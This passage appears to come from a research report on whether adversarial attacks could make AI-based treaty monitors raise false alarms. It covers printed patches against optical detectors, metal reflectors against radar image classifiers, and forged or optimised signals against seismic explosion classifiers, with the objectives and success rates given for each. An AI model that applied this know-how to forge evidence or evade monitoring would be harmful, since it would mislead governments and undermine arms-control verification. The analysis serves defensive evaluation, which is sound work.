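Hartnett and colleagues also blame scale for the failure. The smaller patch they designed on satellite images was 160 pixels wide, or 48 m on the ground, but they printed it at 1.2 m, about 40 times smaller. In a digital check, shrinking a patch to 89.5 per cent of its original size removed its effect. A larger patch of 320 pixels would cover 96 m, which is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' estimate that an attacker might need patches at least as large as football fields against distant sensors. Scale varies less from a satellite than from a drone because the satellite keeps to its orbit, but a tilted view still changes how much ground each pixel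 covers.

The desert test used a weak form of the attack. The team trained only one patch on randomly resized views, and this did not improve it. Du and colleagues simulated size, rotation and lighting for all their outdoor patches and knew the scene in advance. The two experiments are therefore compatible. Printed patches can weaken a detector from a few tens of metres when the attacker knows the place and the detector, but they failed from about 120 m in a less carefully prepared test.

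In 2026, Shrestha and colleagues added a small physical test, in which they put printed decals on die-cast model vehicles and photographed them from close up. This gives the same geometry as photographing a full-size vehicle from much farther away. In 21 pairs of photographs, equivalent to heights of about 20 to 50 m, the detector found the vehicle every time, with or without the decal. The decals worked only once, in a closer view outside the range of simulated heights.

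From 21 failures they calculated an upper limit on the true success rate:

1 − 0.05^(1/21) = 0.133.

If the decal worked 13.3 per cent of the time, 21 failures in a row would happen only 5 per cent of the time, which makes 13.3 per cent the upper limit on its success rate at 95 per cent confidence. The team had measured 12.1 per cent in simulation, which is below that limit, so the test cannot show that printing weakened the attack. The limit may also be too low, because the 21 pairs came from only seven camera positions. If each position counts as one trial, the limit rises to about 35 per cent. Shrestha and colleagues warn against applying their figure to full-size vehicles outdoors.

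### Making a detector report something that is not there

All of those field tests were attempts to hide a vehicle or to degrade detection in general. The best physical evidence on false alarms comes from research on road signs, which used cameras near the ground.

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, attacked the detector YOLO v2. It divides an image into 361 cells and considers five boxes in each, 1,805 in total. For each box it calculates the confidence that the box contains any object, and a probability for each of 80 types of object. It keeps a box only if the product of the confidence and the highest probability exceeds a threshold, 0.1 in these experiments.

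To hide a stop sign, the attacker has to reduce the highest stop-sign probability among all 1,805 boxes until the detector reports none, but creating one takes only a single box. The creation attack by Eykholt and colleagues therefore first raises a box's confidence above 0.2, then raises the probability that the object is a stop sign. Once that probability exceeds 0.5, the product of the two is above 0.1 and the detector reports a sign.

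The researchers printed the resulting pattern as stickers, put several copies on a cupboard and an office wall, and filmed them from within 10 feet (3 m). The detector reported stop signs in 25 to 79 per cent of the frames, depending on the video. The researchers called the result preliminary because they had spent much less time on this attack than on hiding real signs from the detector. It was also more sensitive than the hiding attack to the size of the sticker, the surroundings and the movement of the camera. Their poster for hiding a stop sign worked in 72.5 per cent of frames outdoors, in videos that began 30 feet (9 m) from the sign.

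Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing isn't Believing*, extended the range to 25 m. They called the creation attack an "appearing attack", and minimised

(1 − *C*) + *β* Σⱼ |*pⱼ* − *yⱼ*|².

Here *C* is the detector's confidence in the box where the poster sits, *pⱼ* is the probability it gives to object type *j*, and *yⱼ* is the value the attacker wants *pⱼ* to have, high for a stop sign and low for everything else. The first term makes the detector report an object, the second makes it apply the attacker's chosen label, and *β* sets the balance between them.

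The team also designed the attack to work at different distances. The detector they attacked, YOLO v3, looks for large, medium and small objects separately. They targeted the part that finds small objects, which relies on fewer pixels and is easier to fool. They nested two patterns in one poster, so that the whole poster acts as the pattern from far away and the centre alone does from close up.

Researchers filmed a 60 cm poster with phone cameras. On a cloudy day it caused false stop sign detections in more than 98 per cent of frames at 5 to 10 m, from every angle they tried up to 60 degrees. The rate stayed above 80 per cent out to 25 m from straight ahead. On a sunny day the rate dropped quickly beyond 15 m, which they attributed to reflections.

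By contrast, the average success of their hiding attack rose with distance, from 70 per cent at 10 to 15 m to 89 per cent at 20 to 25 m, and was also higher at wide angles. Distance makes a sign harder to recognise, which helps an attacker who wants the detector to miss it but hinders one who needs the camera to capture enough detail for the detector to find a sign. This is a reason to expect that, with equally large printed patterns, causing false alarms in a monitor hundreds of kilometres away would be harder than hiding objects from it.

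Hartnett and colleagues looked for both false detections and missed objects in overhead images. When they digitally pasted a patch into satellite images, the detector reported many objects that were not there, mostly inside the patch but sometimes beyond its edges, and missed some real objects nearby. In images taken from aircraft, the patch also created false detections, but the detector still found the real objects. These creation attacks used patches that increased the detector's overall loss without aiming for a chosen label. Making the detector report one particular kind of object would be harder.

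The printed versions worked only at close range. Phone photographs of the sheets produced many false detections, while a photograph of a blank white wall produced none. The false detections inside the patches disappeared when the team photographed the Jeep by phone with the patches attached, and none appeared in the drone footage. The detector they had trained on satellite images was also poor. It scored 0.05 on its own test images, compared with 0.28 for the winner of a public competition on the same collection, and it reported spurious objects in the desert background that the patches had not caused. A false detection in one frame would therefore have been weak evidence that a patch worked.

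Zhang and colleagues do show a different kind of invented object. In example frames from about 100 feet, detectors reported the patched Jeep as two objects. A monitor checking vehicle numbers against a treaty limit would have counted one too many. The frames do not establish how often this happened, and the attackers did not design the patch to cause it.

In simulation, Shrestha and colleagues tested a decal that pushed every pixel away from its correct label. It was not designed specifically to create false vehicle detections, and the share of background that the model labelled as vehicle rose only slightly, from 0.2 to 0.7 per cent.

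### Why hiding results leave the question open

The success of patches that hide objects can make false alarms look easier to cause than they are. A hiding patch has to lower the score of an object that is already there, and covering part of the object helps, as Du and colleagues showed with random patches. A patch meant to create a false detection gets no help from covering things and has to supply enough evidence for an object by itself.

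Failed attempts to hide objects can make false alarms look harder to cause than they are. The 1.2 m patch on the Jeep had to fit on the vehicle's roof, but a pattern meant to create a false object can cover bare ground or the roof of a large building, where 9 m or even 48 m may be available. Zhang and colleagues concluded that very large patches are practical only for objects that stay roughly in place. This seriously restricts someone hiding a mobile launcher but hardly matters to a forger, who has no real object to move. The forger does need control of the site.

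Low success rates also matter more in creation tests than in hiding tests. A patch that works in 25 per cent of frames may still raise a false alarm, because one image may be enough, but it is nearly useless for hiding an object that has to go undetected in every image.

An experiment to settle the question for satellites would need a large printed pattern on the ground, images taken from orbit or at the same resolution, a chosen false label, and an unoptimised pattern of equal size for comparison. None of the tests described here met all four of these requirements.

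### When a plain decoy would be cheaper

Hartnett and colleagues argue that adversarial patches are a serious threat only if they work at least as well as simpler tricks, such as ordinary camouflage or a printed picture of the object. They did not test the simpler tricks, and Zhang and colleagues left decoys and false positives to later work, so the comparison rests on argument rather than experiment.

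An attacker who uses a decoy that physically resembles an object doesn't need a copy of the model, or a pattern that transfers from one model to another. Decoys also suit coarse images better than optimised patterns do. Eykholt and colleagues noticed that distance, poor light and sharp angles wiped out the details of their patterns and left only the shape, general colour and lettering of the sign. In a satellite image where a vehicle is a handful of pixels wide, a decoy still has the right outline, while an optimised pattern of the same size loses almost all its detail.

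Ordinary, unoptimised objects can also add to a model's evidence. In simulations by Shrestha and colleagues, one model missed much of the plain body of a box truck, but putting a grey square on the roof improved the model's outline of the truck in 96 per cent of cases.

A decoy's bigger advantage over a printed pattern comes after the software flags an image. A patch that hides something raises no flag, so probably nobody looks at the image, but a patch that creates a false object leads an analyst to the pattern. The analyst will see a brightly coloured square and no launcher, and software that searches for patches, which a later section covers, may detect it first. A good decoy can fool the analyst as well as the model, at least until someone visits the site or takes a sharper picture. Anyone who wants an accusation to reach a government would therefore usually do better with a decoy.

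A patch makes more sense when the attacker wants the analyst to find nothing when checking an alarm. A state that hopes to discredit the software might prefer a flag that looks like an obvious machine error, and someone who wants to waste analysts' time might want many flags from cheap printed sheets. Both plans depend on patterns that work from the air, and those in the drone test did not. The patterns would also show up in satellite images, where a field of strange coloured squares would be difficult to explain as an accident.

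## Reflectors against radar image classifiers

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends out microwave pulses from an aircraft or satellite and makes a picture from the echoes. Unlike ordinary cameras, it doesn't need daylight or a clear sky, because it supplies its own microwaves and these pass through cloud and smoke. A monitor can therefore use it to look at a closed site at night or in bad weather. In *SAIPAS*, Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025) count 55 radar satellites belonging to two companies, Capella Space and ICEYE, as of June 2025.

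### From echoes to a picture

The delay of an echo gives the distance to whatever reflected it. A pulse that spans a band of frequencies *B* wide can separate two points whose distances from the radar differ by

*c*/(2*B*),

where *c* is the speed of light. For the 591 MHz band that Lemeire and colleagues simulated, this is about 25 cm.

Delay alone cannot separate two points at the same distance, so the radar records echoes of the same ground from many positions along its path. Software then combines them in phase, as if one very long antenna had received them all. To separate points *ρ* apart at frequency *f*, the radar has to view them across an angle *φ*, where

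sin(*φ*/2) = *c*/(4*fρ*).

To distinguish points 30 cm apart, a 9.6 GHz radar must view them across an angle of about 3 degrees. An aircraft 4.5 km away covers that angle in about 235 m of flight, and a satellite 600 km away covers it in about 31 km of orbit. Because the satellite's longer path makes up for the distance, its image can be as sharp as the aircraft's. Patterns printed to fool ordinary cameras lose detail as the camera gets higher, but a reflector on the ground does not have this problem with radar.

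Radar images are grey, and brightness shows how much of the radar pulse came back. Smooth ground deflects the pulse away and looks dark, while metal objects with right angles look bright. Objects also cast radar shadows, and mostly only the side facing the radar shows up, so one vehicle looks different from each direction. RAND's Zhang and colleagues doubted that a layperson could tell apart the military vehicles in their sample images, although a trained analyst could, and they called it highly tempting to give the job to AI. Lemeire and colleagues think this difficulty helps attackers, since the victim probably relies on an algorithm and a person is less likely to notice a strange bright spot.

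Classifiers do very well on the standard test, MSTAR, a 1990s US military collection of images of ten kinds of vehicle. The five models in *SAIPAS* labelled between 98.8 and 99.7 per cent of its test images correctly. But each image is cropped with the vehicle roughly in the centre, which makes the task easier than searching a landscape.

Sources differ on how fragile radar image classifiers are. According to *ARMOR* (2026), noise and low contrast make them more sensitive to small changes than classifiers of ordinary photographs. According to *SRAW-Attack* (2026), radar images hold so little information that an attack often has to make changes that are easier to see, and classifiers rely heavily on the background around the object. Both claims could be true if they refer to different kinds of change.

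### Metal in place of paint

A printed pattern that confuses a camera does nothing to a radar image, because the strength of an echo depends on a surface's shape, roughness and electrical properties, whatever its colour. Radar-absorbing paint weakens echoes, so it could help hide an object but not fake one. Zhang and colleagues thought its cost made it unlikely to be used on ground objects.

Published attacks usually use a corner reflector, three metal plates that meet at right angles like the inside corner of a box. A pulse that bounces off all three plates returns toward the radar. The strength of an echo is expressed as an area, called the radar cross section. The RAND team estimates that a reflector about 30 cm wide can have a radar cross section of 500 m². This is enough to obscure nearby objects.

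A corner reflector is brightest when its corner directly faces the radar, fades to either side and returns almost nothing outside a 90-degree arc. An attacker who does not know the radar's direction in advance therefore needs at least four, facing different ways. Other proposals use reflective stickers or surfaces whose reflection can be switched electronically, a technology that is still developing.

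### Four reflectors from any direction

In earlier simulations, the attacker knew the radar's direction exactly and could point the reflectors at it. Lemeire and colleagues dropped that assumption. Their attacker knows the classifier and the radar's specifications, and must find one arrangement of reflectors, Θ, that works from all directions. The attacker maximises

(1/*N*) Σₙ *L*(*f*(*xₙ* + *dₙ*(Θ)), *l*).

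Here *xₙ* is the image of the vehicle from direction *n*, *dₙ*(Θ) is what the reflectors add to it, and *l* is the vehicle's correct label. Thirteen numbers describe an arrangement of four reflectors. The researchers calculated each echo, ran it through a simulation of the radar's own processing and added the result to MSTAR images.

Their main measure is the share of previously correct answers that the attack turned into wrong ones.

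| Reflectors | What the attacker knows of the radar's direction | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Four, placed at random | Nothing | 7.4% |
| Three, optimised | Nothing | 40.7% |
| Four, optimised | Nothing | 69.1% |
| Eight, optimised | Nothing | 82.2% |
| One, optimised | Within 45 degrees | 47.3% |
| One, optimised | Exactly | up to 99.2% |

The gap between 7.4 and 69.1 per cent shows that most of the effect came from the calculated arrangement. Optimisation mattered far less for the printed decals that Shrestha and colleagues tested. The 99.2 per cent result is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers measured it on the same image they had used to position the reflector.

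The lower rows matter more for satellites, because an attacker can work out the viewing geometry from the satellite's orbit (Peng, Peng and colleagues, 2024, *Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR*).

The attack in *SAIPAS* makes a classifier mistake one kind of vehicle for another. It does not hide vehicles from a detector or make them appear on empty ground. It could still cause a false alarm, because two of the ten MSTAR vehicles are a lorry and a bulldozer, and a lorry labelled as a tank might look like a breach of a treaty that bans tanks from an area. The published average counts every wrong label equally, so it does not show how often this happened. If the errors were spread evenly across the nine wrong labels, each label would appear in about 8 per cent of images. They probably aren't, because earlier research reviewed by Peng and colleagues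 found that the wrong answers of radar classifiers follow a pattern related to the object's structure.

Lemeire and colleagues also had to guess how bright the reflectors would be, because MSTAR stores brightness on an arbitrary scale. They set a reflector's peak at half the average maximum brightness of the vehicles. They did not model radar shadows or echoes that bounce between the reflector and the vehicle. An arrangement calculated for one vehicle needs realigning whenever the vehicle moves relative to its surroundings.

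A revision of the paper from about October 2026 still states that no such attack has been validated in flight. The Chinese-language review *SAR目标识别对抗攻击综述* describes earlier methods as only "pseudo-physical" because they account for radar scattering in the finished image, not in the process that forms it. *SAIPAS* partly addresses that criticism by simulating the process, but nobody has tested the reflectors on the ground with an airborne radar.

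### Scatterers on the vehicle, and attackers without real images

Some earlier attacks placed reflectors in radar shadows. An object screens these areas from the pulses, so a reflector there sends almost nothing back. An attack calculated from the image alone may still choose them, since shadows contain much of the information about a vehicle's shape. Ye, Kannan and colleagues (2023), in *Realistic Scatterer Based Adversarial Attacks on SAR Image Classifiers*, added a term to the attacker's objective that rewards positions on the vehicle itself. They simulated one to three scatterers on 100 MSTAR images, against nine classifiers.

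Their method succeeded more often than the older one, but the comparison was biased in its favour. Before scoring, the researchers removed every scatterer that lay off the vehicle, and the older method was not designed to keep scatterers on it. The scatterers are mathematical descriptions with seven parameters, such as length and brightness, so an attacker would still have to build metal objects to match. The researchers' stated aim was to stop a radar from recognising a real vehicle, and they counted any wrong label as success. The results are therefore not evidence that the method could cause a false detection on empty ground.

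Attackers are also unlikely to have the radar images used to train a monitor's model. Peng and colleagues studied whether an attacker with only simulated images of the vehicles could fool a classifier trained on measured ones. In a digital test that changed pixels directly, the average success rate against other models fell from 51.9 per cent with measured data to 25.0 per cent with simulated data. Adjusting the attacker's model to respond more consistently when noise altered an image raised the rate to 47.4 per cent.

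When the test was repeated with three simulated scatterers in each of 100 images, average success against four classifiers rose from 26.25 to 35.25 per cent. Success again meant any wrong label for a real vehicle. The classifiers' training data included the same measured images, so results on new images might differ.

In one side experiment, adding noise to the simulated training images raised the accuracy of the attacker's surrogate model on real images from 66 to 91 per cent, but attacks built on it succeeded less often. For defenders, this means that an attacker cannot judge how useful a surrogate will be for attacks by how well it recognises vehicles.

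### A detector that learned to ignore the glare

RAND's experiment used a detector, which has to find vehicles before it classifies them. Zhang and colleagues trained it on MSTAR vehicles pasted into larger radar scenes, and it reached a mean average precision of 57 per cent. The score fell to 32 per cent when they added a simulated reflector at the centre of each vehicle, but stayed at 57 per cent when they scattered reflectors at random.

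The drop in score combines missed vehicles and wrong labels, neither of which is a false alarm. The reflectors at vehicle centres were not adversarial in the strict sense, because nobody had optimised their positions. They probably worked more like glare. However, in a few images the team did try every possible position for three reflectors, and found that they did the most damage when clustered around one vehicle.

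The random placement came closest to testing whether reflectors can create false targets, because many of those reflectors must have fallen on bare ground. If they had produced many confident false vehicle detections, the average precision should have dropped. But average precision ranks detections by confidence, so false detections that score lower than the real vehicles hardly affect it. They would still reach an analyst if the alarm threshold were low.

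After the team retrained the detector on examples with a reflector at the centre of the vehicle, its score with reflectors present returned to 56 per cent. They concluded that reflectors are a poor way to hide, especially since bright spots attract attention and might prompt the other side to send an optical sensor. They did not test an attacker who calculates new reflector positions against the retrained model. Adversarial training, the more general method of mixing attacked images into the training set, often needs wider or deeper networks that take more computing power to run, according to *ARMOR*.

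This retraining might even make false alarms easier to cause. If every reflector in the new examples has a vehicle under it, the detector may learn to treat a bright point as a sign of a vehicle. To prevent that, engineers would have to include examples of reflectors on empty ground, labelled as empty. RAND's results do not cover this case. An operator who has had a few false alarms would at least have such examples, because the analysts would have seen each one.

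### Phantom ships

The strongest published evidence of false detections in radar images comes from tests on ship images that involved no reflectors. Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026), in *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*, calculated a patch that darkens part of an image. They sized and placed it using the known positions of the ships, and compared it with three older attacks that paste a bright pattern at a random position. All the tests were digital and used 100 images. The table shows results for a detector fully known to the attacker. The darkening patch also lowered the accuracy of five other detectors that were not used to design it.

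| Attack | Position | Ships missed | False detections per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4.0% | 0.043 |
| DPatch | Random | 6.5% | 0.052 |
| RobustDPatch | Random | 8.7% | 0.143 |
| AdvPatch | Random | 30.4% | 0.668 |
| Darkening patch | On the ships | 41.3% | 1.021 |

The darkening patch raised false detections about 24-fold, but around real ships. A box drawn too far from a ship counts as both a miss and a false detection, so some of these false detections may be badly placed boxes. The AdvPatch row may be better evidence that a patch can make a detector report ships that don't exist. Its patch covered 15 per cent of the image at a random position, so it often lay mostly on background, and false detections still rose about 15-fold. But the test did not require a patch that a radar could record.

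Each of these attacks increased the detector's total error, but none aimed to make it detect ships that weren't there. Zhang, Qin and Wang suggest that a jammer could produce their darkening effect by sending a signal that combines with the real echoes, but they did not try it. A reflector could not easily replace the jammer, because it adds brightness.

### Turning empty ground into a target

No reflector study tested whether reflectors in an empty scene could make a detector report a vehicle. The MSTAR classifiers can't be used to test this, because all ten of their labels are vehicles and they would assign one even to an image of a bare field. A forger has to fool the detector that runs before the classifier, and only RAND's experiment tested reflectors against a detector.

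A useful experiment would take measured images of empty ground, optimise the reflectors for one chosen label, and compare the false detections with those caused by the same number of randomly placed reflectors. It would also test a detector already trained on empty scenes with reflectors. A flight test could then show whether the effect occurs outside the simulation.

Reflectors could plausibly succeed or fail at faking a vehicle in a satellite radar image. They add brightness, which helps more with faking an object than with hiding one, and a satellite's predictable orbit lets a forger prepare for a single pass. But a tank about 7 m long spans more than 20 pixels at 30 cm each and casts a shadow, while a small reflector adds a bright point with hardly any shadow. An analyst could look for the missing shadow or compare the radar image with an optical one, which a later section covers.

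A forger with more equipment might not need to fool the classifier. Zhang and colleagues note that some transmitters can copy a radar's pulses and insert false information anywhere in the scene, which could deceive people as well as software. The technique requires very accurate tracking of the radar, and they left a study of how well it works to specialists.

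## Seismic classifiers and why many stations constrain an attacker

An attacker using a printed pattern or a radar reflector has to fool only one sensor at a time, but a tremor reaches every seismometer within range, travelling through different rock to each. To make the test-ban network report an explosion that never happened, an attacker must either mislead several stations with one signal or alter the data from individual stations.

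### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

An underground explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction. This mainly produces P waves, which squeeze and stretch the ground along their path and arrive first. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, which puts more energy into S waves. These shake the ground from side to side and arrive later. A high ratio of P-wave to S-wave amplitude (the P/S ratio) therefore suggests an explosion.

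Seismologists also compare two magnitudes of the same event. The body-wave magnitude, *m_b*, measures P waves that travel through the Earth's interior. The surface-wave magnitude, *M_s*, measures slower waves that travel along the surface. An explosion usually produces weaker surface waves than an earthquake with the same *m_b*, so a large difference *m_b* − *M_s* suggests an explosion. The comparison works best on larger events, because the surface waves of small ones disappear in the background noise.

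Nobody can place a bomb 30 km down, so an event at that depth is natural, while a shallow event could be natural or an explosion. For small events close to the stations, seismologists can compare the local magnitude, based on the strongest shaking, with the coda magnitude, based on how long the shaking takes to die away. Kharita, Denolle and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration of Machine Learning Methods to Seismic Event Discrimination*, caution that a difference between the two magnitudes can indicate a shallow source of any type.

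The P/S ratio is unreliable at a single station. *Evaluating Physics Informed Neural Network Performance for Seismic Discrimination* (Kong, Walter and colleagues, 2024) tested the simple rule that an event is an explosion if the ratio exceeds 1, using records made within 250 km of the source. The rule misclassified about 10 per cent of the earthquake records and about 35 per cent of the explosion records. A monitor using this rule with one station would therefore raise a false alarm for roughly one earthquake in ten, even without an attacker. One reason for the errors is that sources radiate unevenly, so a station in the wrong direction can record a misleading ratio. Averaging the ratio over many stations makes it more reliable.

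### What neural networks add

A neural network can learn further differences between explosions and earthquakes from the recorded shaking itself. Its input is either the wave trace or a spectrogram, a picture of how the strength of each frequency changes over time. Kong, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Combining Deep Learning with Physics Based Features in Explosion-Earthquake Discrimination*, tested such a network on earthquakes and 90 chemical explosions in four regions of the western United States. The probability that a randomly chosen explosion record scored higher than a randomly chosen earthquake record was 0.872 for the P/S ratio alone and 0.99 for the network.

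The network did much worse when the researchers trained it on three regions and tested it on the fourth, while the P/S ratio did only slightly worse. A two-branch model that uses both the waveform and the P/S ratio did best in all four of these tests. In the 2024 study, the team instead penalised a network during training whenever its output contradicted the P/S rule. This did not help consistently, and the two-branch model still did better.

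The extra branch should make an attack harder, because a change designed to fool the waveform branch would also have to outweigh a P/S ratio that indicates the opposite class. How much harder is unclear. In familiar regions the two-branch model scored 0.99, the same as the network alone, so its decisions there may depend mostly on the waveform.

Kharita and colleagues compared many models on about 200,000 records of more than 70,000 events from the Pacific Northwest of the United States. The models classified each record as an earthquake, an explosion, noise or a "surface event", mostly rockfalls and avalanches. On 8,000 test records, split evenly among the four labels, the best neural networks were right 92 to 94 per cent of the time. The best random forest, a program that combines many decision trees built on hand-chosen measurements, reached 89 per cent.

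The recommended network, QuakeXNet, has only 70,708 parameters and processes a day of one station's data in about nine seconds. It is available in open software, so an attacker facing a monitor that used it unchanged would have white-box knowledge.

The hour of the day was the most important measurement in one of the random forests, because quarries blast in the daytime, but it added little to the overall accuracy. Anyone who can set off a signal can choose the hour, so a treaty monitor should give it no weight.

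An "explosion" label is also not enough to accuse a state of breaking the test-ban treaty, which permits chemical explosions. About 99 per cent of the explosions in the Pacific Northwest data are probably quarry blasts. Analysts would need other evidence, such as radioactive gases, to conclude that an explosion was nuclear.

Seismic classifiers are less accurate on unfamiliar data. When Kharita and colleagues tested their first network on blasts recorded close to the source, it labelled 99 as explosions and 82 as surface events. QuakeXNet, trained on more nearby blasts and more surface events from around the world, labelled 130 as explosions and 33 as surface events.

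New instruments cause a similar problem. Skotnica, Pecha and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning approaches to seismic event classification in the Ostrava region*, trained a model on about 40,000 Czech records from 1992 to 2002. It almost never confused blasts with natural earthquakes in that archive, but it failed on records from a modern station nearby. A model trained on both sets scored 0.96 on the old records and 0.92 on the new ones, where 1 is perfect and every label counts equally.

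Their best model used a network design made for photographs. Chien and Liu likewise adapted pretrained image classifiers to about 100,000 records of earthquakes and blasts in eastern Canada. Methods for attacking image classifiers could probably be adapted to such models easily, at least by someone who can edit the recorded data.

### Wrong labels in the catalogue

Kharita and colleagues used QuakeXNet to look for mistakes in analysts' event labels. They selected events where the model gave a different label a probability above 0.9, then kept those where the disagreement persisted when they combined several stations. Analysts reviewed some of these. An earlier version of the study with the same title (Kharita, Denolle and colleagues, 2025) estimates how many labels are wrong in each class.

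| Original label | Events checked | Confident disagreements | Left after combining stations | What the review found | Estimated share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface event | 769 | 65 | 22 | 8 earthquakes, 4 likely volcanic earthquakes | 1.5–8.4% |
| Explosion | 3,490 | 233 | 17 | 5 earthquakes, 4 confirmed explosions, the rest unclear | 0.3–6% |
| Earthquake | 33,719 | 1,652 | 288 | 9 explosions among up to 50 reviewed | 0.2–5% |

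The upper figure for surface events matches 65 out of 769, so it appears to count every confident disagreement between the model and the catalogue as a wrong label. The lower figure matches the 12 cases that the analysts confirmed as errors or thought were likely errors. The true rate could lie outside this range because the check misses wrong labels that the model agrees with, and the model was trained on the same catalogue.

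During a 2011 survey in southern California, the official catalogue listed 76 earthquakes in the area. Kong, Wang and colleagues note that six of them were the surveyors' own explosions, which gives a similar error rate, about 8 per cent. Nobody planted these mistakes, but a model trained on them will repeat some of them.

The same audit shows that requiring stations to agree reduces ordinary false alarms. The model mislabelled 4,528 of the 33,719 earthquakes, or 13 per cent, mostly as explosions. It was highly confident in the wrong label for 4.9 per cent of the earthquakes, and the error persisted across more than two stations for only 0.9 per cent. Part of that drop may be because few stations recorded the smaller events.

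### Few nuclear tests to learn from

States have carried out about 2,000 nuclear tests, almost all at a small number of sites and before the test-ban treaty opened for signature in 1996. North Korea is the only country known to have tested underground this century, according to the Royal Astronomical Society's *End of nuclear secrecy*. The article describes underground tests as "99% detectable" with improved statistics, but any such figure has to be based on these past explosions.

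Barama and Kong (2025), in *Global and Regional Explosion Discrimination*, trained a classifier on digital and old analogue recordings at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. They made the 25,170 nuclear records in their training set by shifting the start of each recording three times, which suggests about 8,400 separate recordings, many from repeated tests at the same places. Accuracy was about 90 per cent, and slightly lower for stations relatively close to the source.

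If most of the nuclear test signals used to train a model passed through the same rock, the model might treat the rock's effect on the signal as a sign of a nuclear test, and then raise a false alarm for any tremor near an old test site. Barama and Kong kept all the data from each test site in either the training or the evaluation set, which guards against overrating a model that has made this mistake. They also held back the North Korean tests to see how the model handled a new region. *Global nuclear blast discrimination using a convolutional neural network* reports that an earlier classifier was right on more than 95 per cent of its validation signals.

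Chemical explosions, which scientists can still set off, can partly fill the gap. On 30 September 2026 the US National Nuclear Security Administration detonated one underground to improve the detection of low-yield nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). Infrasound data are also scarce. *Detecting Large Explosions with Machine Learning Models Trained on Synthetic Infrasound Data* used 28,000 simulated events because there were too few real ones. Its classifiers separated the simulated explosions from background noise with more than 90 per cent accuracy.

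### One signal, many paths

The shaking that station *i* records is

*uᵢ* = *s* ∗ *gᵢ* + *nᵢ*.

Here *s* is the signal that leaves the source, *nᵢ* is the background noise at the station, and *gᵢ* describes the path through the ground. Specifically, *gᵢ* is what the station would record from a single sharp knock at the source, including all the echoes and delays. The convolution ∗ replaces each instant of *s* with a copy of *gᵢ* scaled to the strength of *s* at that instant, then adds up the copies.

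An attacker at the source controls only *s*. The rock determines every *gᵢ*, so the same signal arrives in a different form at each station. The attacker's problem resembles designing a printed pattern that must fool a camera from unknown angles, except that the stations record all the "photographs" at once and the network can compare them.

A simplified calculation shows what each additional station costs the attacker. Suppose every station uses the same linear classifier, and the attacker has to raise each station's score by *q*. A change *d* to the source signal raises the score at station *i* by the product ⟨*aᵢ*, *d*⟩, where the vector *aᵢ* combines the classifier's weights with the path to that station. If *A* is the length of *aᵢ*, the smallest change that fools one station has size *q*/*A*. Now suppose that a change designed for one station has no effect on the others, so that the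 vectors are perpendicular. The smallest change that fools all *k* stations is then

|*d*| = √*k* · *q*/*A*.

Fooling nine stations would require three times the amplitude and nine times the energy needed to fool one. The same is true if the network averages the nine scores. With a majority vote, the attacker needs to fool only five stations, and the amplitude factor falls to about 2.2. *PRIME-DP* (2024) describes a classifier that gives each event the label most stations chose. The classifier reached 95.2 per cent accuracy on ordinary data.

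If the vectors all point the same way, extra stations make the attack no harder. If two of them point in opposite directions, no signal can fool both stations. Real stations probably fall between these cases, and signals reaching two neighbouring stations share much of their path. Engineers want a classifier that works at every station, so they train it to rely on features that survive any path, but an attacker who could imitate those features would fool many stations at once.

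The P/S ratio is harder to influence from the source. If an attacker strengthens one frequency in *s*, the P and S waves at that frequency grow by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. This holds only in the simple model, with one source mechanism and no overlap between P and S waves. A real chemical explosion changes the mechanism, but classifiers would correctly label it an explosion, so it would be a decoy for a nuclear test rather than an adversarial example.

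The attacker also needs to know the paths. They can be estimated from records of earlier events at the same place, but small errors could spoil a carefully calculated signal. Vibrating machines can produce a precise signal but only a weak one, and the stronger signal from explosives is hard to control. No published experiment has measured how much of a calculated signal would remain after travelling hundreds of kilometres.

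### Taking over a station's data link

An attacker on a station's data link has far more control, because they can replace *uᵢ* with any record they like. The rock and the strength of the source don't limit them, but other obstacles do.

The test-ban stations sign their data digitally, so the data centre can check that a record came from the station and detect changes made after signing. To get around this, an attacker would have to steal the signing key or interfere before the data are signed, for instance by shaking the ground beside the sensor. The signature would still be valid in that second case, because it doesn't verify what moved the sensor.

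Other stations provide a second check. For strong signals, where noise matters little, the model above becomes a multiplication at each frequency, *Uᵢ* = *S* · *Gᵢ*. The capital letters are the frequency versions of the same quantities. Dividing the records of two stations gives

*Uᵢ*/*Uⱼ* = *Gᵢ*/*Gⱼ*,

in which the source signal has cancelled out. Analysts who have records of an earlier event at the same place know roughly what this ratio should be. A forged record at one station will break it unless the forger matches the genuine record at the other. An attacker at the source passes this check automatically, since a real signal travelled along both paths.

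The forger's bigger problem is that other stations will not show the fake event. NET-VISA, which proposes events to the test-ban analysts, assigns a low probability to an event if one station records a strong signal but others that should have recorded it show nothing. The forger would then have to falsify several links. If the chance of breaking into each of three links were 10 per cent and the attempts were independent, the chance of controlling all three would be 0.1 per cent. A flaw in software shared by all the stations would make the attempts dependent and could raise that chance to as high as 10 per cent.

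The organisation sends its data to many governments, so if someone alters an archived record years later, it will no longer match the governments' copies.

An attacker at the source produces records that agree with each other but has little control over what they look like. An attacker on the link has complete control over a single record, but the rest of the network may contradict it. The protection weakens in both cases when stations drop out or become noisy, and *Two kinds of robustness are not the same* (2026) notes that researchers have paid comparatively little attention to how seismic detectors behave in those conditions.

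### The nearest experiments are on sound

We found no published test of adversarial examples against a classifier that separates explosions from earthquakes, or against hydroacoustic or infrasound classifiers. The closest seismic work is a 2020 conference talk, *Towards robust, reliable earthquake detection with deep neural networks*, which used adversarial methods to look for weaknesses in pretrained earthquake detectors. Its abstract gives no success rates and does not specify whether the detectors missed real earthquakes or reported false ones.

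Experiments on audio classifiers are more informative, because these models also work on spectrograms. Dettmer, Bosman and colleagues, in *Audio Classification Models Are Vulnerable to Filter Perturbations*, attacked models that recognise everyday sounds, spoken words and musical instruments. They did not add noise. Instead they calculated a filter, which makes each band of frequencies a little stronger or weaker by a factor that stays constant throughout the recording. For a limit *ε*, every factor *h* had to satisfy

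1 − *ε* ≤ *h* ≤ 1 + *ε*.

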